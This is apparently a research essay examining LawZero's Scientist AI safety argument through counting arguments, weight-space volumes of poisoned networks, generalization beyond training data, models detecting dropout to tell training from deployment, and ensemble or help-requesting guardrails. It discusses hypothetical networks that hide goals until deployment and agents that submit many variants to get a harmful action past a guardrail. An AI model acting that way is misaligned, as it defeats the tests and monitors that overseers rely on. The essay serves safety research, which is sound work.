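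Carlsmith also warns that selection can outweigh a counting argument. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 gradient updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would make up the difference. Selection might well work against schemers, because they must use computation to decide when to behave well. In a rough calculation, this takes 0.1% of the available computation, while a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. By the same arithmetic, about 66,000 halvings that favored dangerous Predictors would cancel LawZero's 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues can reply that no update is designed to favor them, so the dispute is again about accidental enrichment.

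In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this way of reasoning, showing that a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't generalize. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the remaining problems, yet trained networks generalize.

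Belrose and Pope object to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns possibilities equal probability unless there is a reason to favor some of them. Like LawZero, they are optimistic about hidden aims, putting the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. But their objection also applies to the chatbot calculation. If a network guessed each sum independently, its chance of getting half of the unseen problems right would be about 10^−185,000,000. Real networks do it because one method of addition produces all the right answers. Similarly, one bad method of estimating harm could produce thousands of wrong answers.

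In comments on the essay, defenders of counting replied that each possibility should be weighted by its simplicity. Many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks generalize. R_shell is a better quantity than a plain count of functions because it measures fractions under the actual distribution of initial parameters, which includes this weighting. But estimating R_shell by multiplying separate error rates omits the weighting.

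Bertrand's paradox shows how much the choice of weighting can matter. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random in the disk. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses the paradox to argue that a count of outcomes means little unless one knows the process that generates them. In the discussion below the post, its author adds that perhaps a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs repeatedly.

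### Measuring volumes

The estimate for Pythia 31M comes from Scherlis and Belrose, who tried to replace such intuitions with measurements. They start from a trained network's weights and move in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original's by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume of weight settings that behave almost identically. They measure volume under the distribution of initial weights, so it equals the probability of drawing such a network at random.

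Scherlis and Belrose's most relevant experiment used two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for bad performance on a separate set of pictures. Both did well on the ordinary training data. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller volume than the normal one. They saw this difference even when they measured the volume using only training pictures on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope similar measurements will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming.

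This is some evidence for LawZero's view, because a network with deliberately added failures was rarer. But the poisoned network had to learn those failures on top of its ordinary task, while a Predictor with a shortcut has failed to learn something. Scherlis and Belrose found that volume generally shrinks during training as a network learns more, so a Predictor that never learned to recognize one kind of harm might occupy a larger volume than one that did. Nobody seems to have compared the two at equal loss.

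The method can also greatly underestimate volumes, because a high-dimensional region can extend very far in a few directions that random sampling almost never finds. It is very unlikely to overestimate them by much. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, which raised some estimates by millions of orders of magnitude or more. They say it is still unclear how close the results are to the true volumes. A safety case that bounds R_shell needs an upper limit on the volume of all dangerous Predictors in a band, but this method gives something closer to a lower limit, and only for the region around a network that somebody has already found.

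### LawZero's proposed test

Bengio and colleagues suggest a test that could show their premises are wrong. Researchers would train many Predictors from independent random starts, record the loss band each one ends up in, and search those bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

Measuring the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous requires unbiased samples, because an adversarial search can find dangerous ones however rare they are. For example, Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which poisoned networks lay close to good ones in weight space, yet ordinary training avoided them. Bengio and colleagues mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, as one possible sampling tool. In theory, it samples networks exactly as the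 strong volume hypothesis describes, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long.

Researchers could skip R_shell and C_bad and directly estimate the quantity the theorem bounds, the fraction of trained Predictors that are dangerous. If none of 1,000 independently trained Predictors were dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the true fraction is below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million training runs, again with no dangerous Predictors.

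Bengio and colleagues also propose a test for accidental enrichment. Among Predictors with similar losses, researchers would check whether gradients, curvature or other quantities that affect training can predict which ones are dangerous. If these quantities predict danger well, that would suggest training can concentrate on the dangerous Predictors. They think adding noise to training might weaken such effects, but they haven't tested this.

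Independence is much easier to test. Suppose researchers give each of 1,000 small Predictors 100 related questions about harm, and the average error rate is 1%. If the errors are independent, a given Predictor has less than a one in ten million chance of making ten or more. Even a few Predictors with that many errors would be strong evidence that their errors have a common cause. Researchers could then look inside those networks for the criterion responsible.

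## Inputs that training did not cover

Two Predictors in the same loss band, even the lowest, can give completely different answers to a question that has no weight in training. Write π(x) for the probability that training draws input x, p_x for the true distribution of the outcome given x, and q_x for the network's answer. The expected logarithmic loss is

Σ π(x) [H(p_x) + KL(p_x‖q_x)],

where H is the entropy. The inputs with π(x) greater than zero are the *support* of the training distribution. For any other input the whole term is zero whatever the network answers. Strict propriety therefore fixes the answers on the support and nowhere else.

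### Eight flips

Coin networks A, B and C all give exact answers for four flips. A applies Bayes' rule, B looks up the number of heads in a table, and C looks up the share of heads. Suppose the networks are trained only on four flips and then receive eight, four of which are heads. The odds of "biased" are 3⁴/256, so the posterior is 0.24, which is what A outputs. B uses the entry for four heads and outputs 0.84, while C uses the entry for a share of 0.50 and outputs 0.36.

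| Heads in eight flips | Posterior and network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.74 | No entry | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.96 | No entry | 0.84 |

C's answers are always too close to 0.5, because the share of heads doesn't reflect that eight flips are more evidence than four. B's answers are much worse, even though all three networks have the same training loss.

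Examining a network's internal computation on the training inputs wouldn't fully settle the matter either. A network D could apply Bayes' rule to four flips and answer 0.01 for any longer sequence. On four flips, its computation could be identical to A's.

Bengio and colleagues link new questions to old data by requiring that every causal mechanism behind a future event also be behind some past event, as the laws of physics are. In the example, the coin that produced the first four flips also produces the next four. This requirement applies to the theories that the posterior averages over. It explains why 0.24 is the right answer for eight flips, but it has no effect on networks B and C, which don't use the theories.

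### Training questions and deployment questions

In theory, Scientist AI has no uncovered inputs, because LawZero's Requirement 3.34 covers every question in the allowed list and the objective averages over all of them. Bengio and colleagues say this turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem. If the loss reaches its minimum, the answer to every allowed question is correct.

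No training run can compute this average. If the list contained every 20-word string from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would have 10^80 questions, and a run that drew a trillion different ones would cover one in 10^68. The gradients come only from the questions drawn, so for all the others a tiny positive weight has the same effect as no weight. The network can still answer those questions well, because it uses the same parameters for every question, but whether it does depends on whether it has learned something like network A or something like network B.

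The paper deals with this gap by assumption. Its Assumption 4.13, the convergence premise behind the limit result, concerns the questions that people and software actually ask after training. Let Q_t be the Predictor after t steps. For some margin δ_t that shrinks to zero, the share of deployment questions with

|Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t

also shrinks to zero. Nothing in the paper derives this from a low training loss.

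A similar bound holds if no kind of question is more than k times as common in deployment as in training. A network that is wrong on a share ε of training questions is then wrong on at most kε of deployment questions. If ε is one in a million and k is 10,000, the limit is 1%. But if deployment includes a kind of question that never appears in training, no finite k exists and this bound does not apply.

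For a guardrail, k could be very large, because another AI system may choose the questions. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial questions outside the scope of their argument.

### Different behavior after deployment

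Network D's strange answers would do little harm in a coin game. A more worrying network would match the posterior throughout training but give answers that serve a goal once deployed. This would not increase its training loss. AI safety researchers disagree about how seriously to take the possibility.

A capable predictor has to select which parts of its input to process, which calculations to run first and when to stop, and training shapes these selections to improve its predictions. Some people worry that a network that can also model its own deployment might select other actions on the same basis, such as manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Until it could model its deployment, such a network would behave exactly like an ordinary predictor, so training would not obviously favor the ordinary one.

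The reply is that this reasoning applies to any behavior outside training. A network that predicts well in training and crashes once deployed has no extra training loss, and neither does one that answers every deployment question with the same irrelevant image. A planner that waits for deployment is therefore a very specific guess among the countless behaviors compatible with the loss. The lack of extra training loss shows that such a planner is possible, but any reason to expect one has to come from the claim about how capable predictors generalize, which remains speculative.

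Critics of the worry also argue that a planner that recognizes deployment perfectly would probably develop from one that recognizes it imperfectly, because gradient descent changes a network in small steps. The imperfect planner would sometimes mistake training for deployment and give a bad answer. Answering 0.01 instead of 0.5 adds 1.61 nats to the expected loss on a question, so making this mistake on one training question in 10,000 would raise the average loss by 0.00016 nats. Training could eliminate this extra loss by improving the recognition or by removing the planning, and removing the planning looks simpler.

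This is fair for clumsy planners, but the pressure weakens as the network gets better at recognizing deployment. If it makes one mistake in a billion questions, the added loss is less than two billionths of a nat. Those who are worried also argue that a network too weak to plan makes no such mistakes, so training may have nothing to correct until the network is already good at recognizing deployment.

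Much therefore depends on how easily a network can distinguish training from deployment. The text of a question offers some clues. For instance, people will ask a deployed system about events that happened after its training records end.

### Recognizing dropout

Some clues may also come from outside the text. *Dropout*, a common training technique, sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training.

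In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters could report these perturbations. They showed each model two sentences, applied dropout or Gaussian noise to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence they had perturbed. Once the perturbation was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right.

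One possible explanation was that the perturbation simply drew the models towards the altered sentence. To check this, the team instead asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly across a range of strengths at which they could locate the perturbation.

The team also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had a perturbation. When there was no perturbation, each model answered "yes" at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise.

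Naming the type of perturbation was much harder. Without examples, only two models, both from the Qwen family, got better at recognizing both types as the strength increased. One, Qwen3-32B, almost always answered "dropout" when the options were "dropout" and "noise". With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it identified strong noise correctly 86.7% of the time. None of the 50 unrelated pairs of labels tested, including "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn the distinction from a few labeled examples in the prompt.

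None of these models had encountered either perturbation in training, according to their technical manuals. The ability also seems to arise before fine-tuning, since the base version of one model, Olmo3.1-32B, could locate perturbations better than chance.

Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that a model might be able to tell from its own activations that it is in training, whatever the prompt contains. Removing dates and other telltale wording would then not be enough to hide this from the model. They argue that developers who want to trust tests of a model's behavior must also make sure it cannot distinguish training from deployment.

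The experiment did not show a network exploiting the difference. The models answered direct questions about perturbations, and nobody tested whether they would change their behavior on other tasks. The perturbation also covered only one sentence, so the models could compare it with the intact rest of the prompt, whereas dropout in real training would affect the whole input. Developers can also avoid this particular signal by training without dropout, as many already do.

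Clues in the content are harder to remove. Fornasiere and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report that the company's recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Those models learn partly from rewards for their actions, unlike the proposed Predictor, so they are poor evidence about its goals, but they suggest that current systems can make this distinction.

Dropout also illustrates the point about support, without involving recognition. With dropout on, the training loss measures a network with random parts missing, while deployment uses the complete network. If dropout removes each of 1,000 activations with probability 0.1, the chance that a training step keeps them all is below 10^−45, so training practically never covers the complete network. Such networks usually work well anyway, but that depends on how they generalize and doesn't follow from the loss.

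### Widening the support

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating artificial questions, for example by sampling small pieces of causal models and asking what would happen after an intervention. In the coin example, the program could simulate sequences of every length up to ten. Networks B and C would no longer reach the minimum loss.

A bigger table would still reach the minimum loss if it had one entry for each combination of flips and heads. That takes 65 entries for lengths up to ten and 501,500 for lengths up to 1,000, while Bayes' rule needs only a running value of the odds. Varied training therefore makes memorizing require more storage than a general method, which is the best reason to expect artificial questions to improve answers to questions outside the generated set.

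But a question generator covers only some of the possible questions. One that starts from known kinds of harm will rarely produce a question about an unknown kind. A network might also learn to tell artificial questions from real ones, and its good answers to the artificial ones would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in deployment.

LawZero's guaranteed weight on harm questions applies only to the group as a whole, and it has another, related weakness. The group is supposed to include every question whose published answer could change the probability of the chosen harm, so developers can't sample from it properly unless they know which answers could do that. For unfamiliar harms, this is close to what they want to learn from the Predictor.

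The Explainer offers another route, which is to break an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a network's direct answers as potentially "brittle out of distribution", and they expect explicit reasoning to generalize better. Eight flips show why it might. Suppose software splits the sequence into two groups of four, each with two heads, and asks a network about each group separately. All three networks answer 0.36, which means odds of 9/16. Because the two coins started out equally likely, the software can multiply the odds:

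9/16 × 9/16 = 81/256,

which gives a posterior of 0.24. Even networks B and C now lead to the right answer. The method succeeds because both parts are on the support and the software combines them correctly. It offers less help if one of the parts is itself unfamiliar, or if the Explainer, which is also a trained network, splits an unusual question badly.

### Asking for help when models disagree

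Another approach is to detect questions that training did not cover, instead of trying to cover every question. Michael Cohen and colleagues described one such system in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), before he co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 papers on Scientist AI. The system learns to imitate a person. It keeps several plausible models of that person and requests help when their predictions differ.

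The system deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, for example by using the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The system takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the person what to do. Cohen and colleagues proved that the system can only make an event so likely if it would be unlikely with the person in charge, and that requests for help quickly become rarer.

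The method would work well on the coin networks. A, B and C agree on all sequences of four flips, so no help is needed there. On eight flips with four heads, they answer 0.24, 0.84 and 0.36, and the disagreement shows that training didn't determine the answer. But the method requires a correct model among the plausible ones. If all of them counted heads, they would agree on 0.84 and the error would go unnoticed.

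A commenter on the post described a case that requires an enormous number of requests for help. There are N decisions and N models, and only one model is correct. On each decision, one model's recommendation differs from all the others. The differing model is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the correct one, and all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. The system cannot identify that decision in advance, so it has to request help every time. If the correct model starts with a probability of one in a trillion, that could mean a trillion requests.

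Another commenter sketched a way to ask less often for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the correct model has a prior probability of at least δ, and all the malicious models together have at most ε. When the models that favor "yes" outweigh those that favor "no" by more than ε, the malicious ones cannot have changed the result, and the system can answer. Otherwise it asks. Each request removes about half of the remaining probability until only about ε is left, and from then on each request removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The total is roughly

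log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.001, this comes to about 17 requests. Whether the method is practical depends on ε/δ, which compares malicious models with the correct one. One participant thought the ratio could well be 2^100 or more, which would make the method hopeless. Even a moderate ratio could require a lot of compute, because the system might have to run that many models for every answer. The same uncertainty about agents inside hypotheses affects the posterior itself.

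An imitator can always query the person it imitates, who can say what they would do. LawZero may have nobody to ask if several of its Predictors disagree about whether a new chemical will cause harm in twenty years. The guardrail can still block the action, but it won't obtain the label that would eliminate the wrong models.

### Ensembles and Bayesian averaging

A simple way to get several models is to train the same network from different random starts, which produces an *ensemble*. Commenters on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a forum post about an early version of Scientist AI, debated whether Bayesian inference would add anything to this method.

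Bengio proposed rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicted major harm. Some commenters expected this to paralyze the system. For instance, one hypothesis might predict harm whenever people wouldn't understand what was going on, which would stop the system from acting in almost every case where people needed its help.

The main critic argued that training a network from a random start is much like drawing one sample from a Bayesian posterior over networks, so an ensemble already approximates that posterior. The approximation is crude for unlikely hypotheses. If a hypothesis has 1% of the weight, an ensemble of ten networks has a 90% chance of missing it. A defender of Bengio's approach replied that with the full posterior, developers could see the 1% and decide case by case whether to act on it. The critic doubted that this would help much, because at such low levels some odd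 hypothesis would always predict harm.

The experimental evidence does not clearly favor either side. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) expected ensembles of Bayesian networks to be better calibrated than ordinary ensembles, but found no such advantage once the ensembles were large enough. *Deep Ensembles Work, but Are They Necessary?* (2022) reports that diversity within an ensemble, however it is measured, does not meaningfully help to detect inputs unlike the training data, which counts against using disagreement between members as a warning.

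Bayesian averaging over the coin networks gets close to the correct answer only if the prior already favors A. Suppose A, B and C start with equal prior probabilities. They fit every sequence of four flips equally well, so their posterior probabilities stay equal however many such sequences arrive. For four heads in eight flips, their average answer is then 0.48, twice the correct value of 0.24. An ensemble with one copy of each network would give the same result.

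LawZero's posterior averages over theories of the world, such as "fair" and "biased", not over networks. That average is exactly 0.24. It defines the right answer to an unfamiliar question, but a trained network may not give that answer, because its output depends on how it generalizes from the questions it was trained on.

Combining several Predictors also requires a usable estimate of harm from each. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes cautious limits on the probability of harm, based on a Bayesian posterior. A forum post introducing the paper concedes that getting the harm estimates probably requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

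How much it helps to have several networks then depends on whether they share the same defects. If a quarter of training runs produced a network without a certain blind spot, ten independent runs would have a 94% chance of producing at least one such network, and the guardrail could block the action when that network disagreed with the others. If every run produced the same blind spot, adding more networks would not help, because they would all give the same wrong answer.
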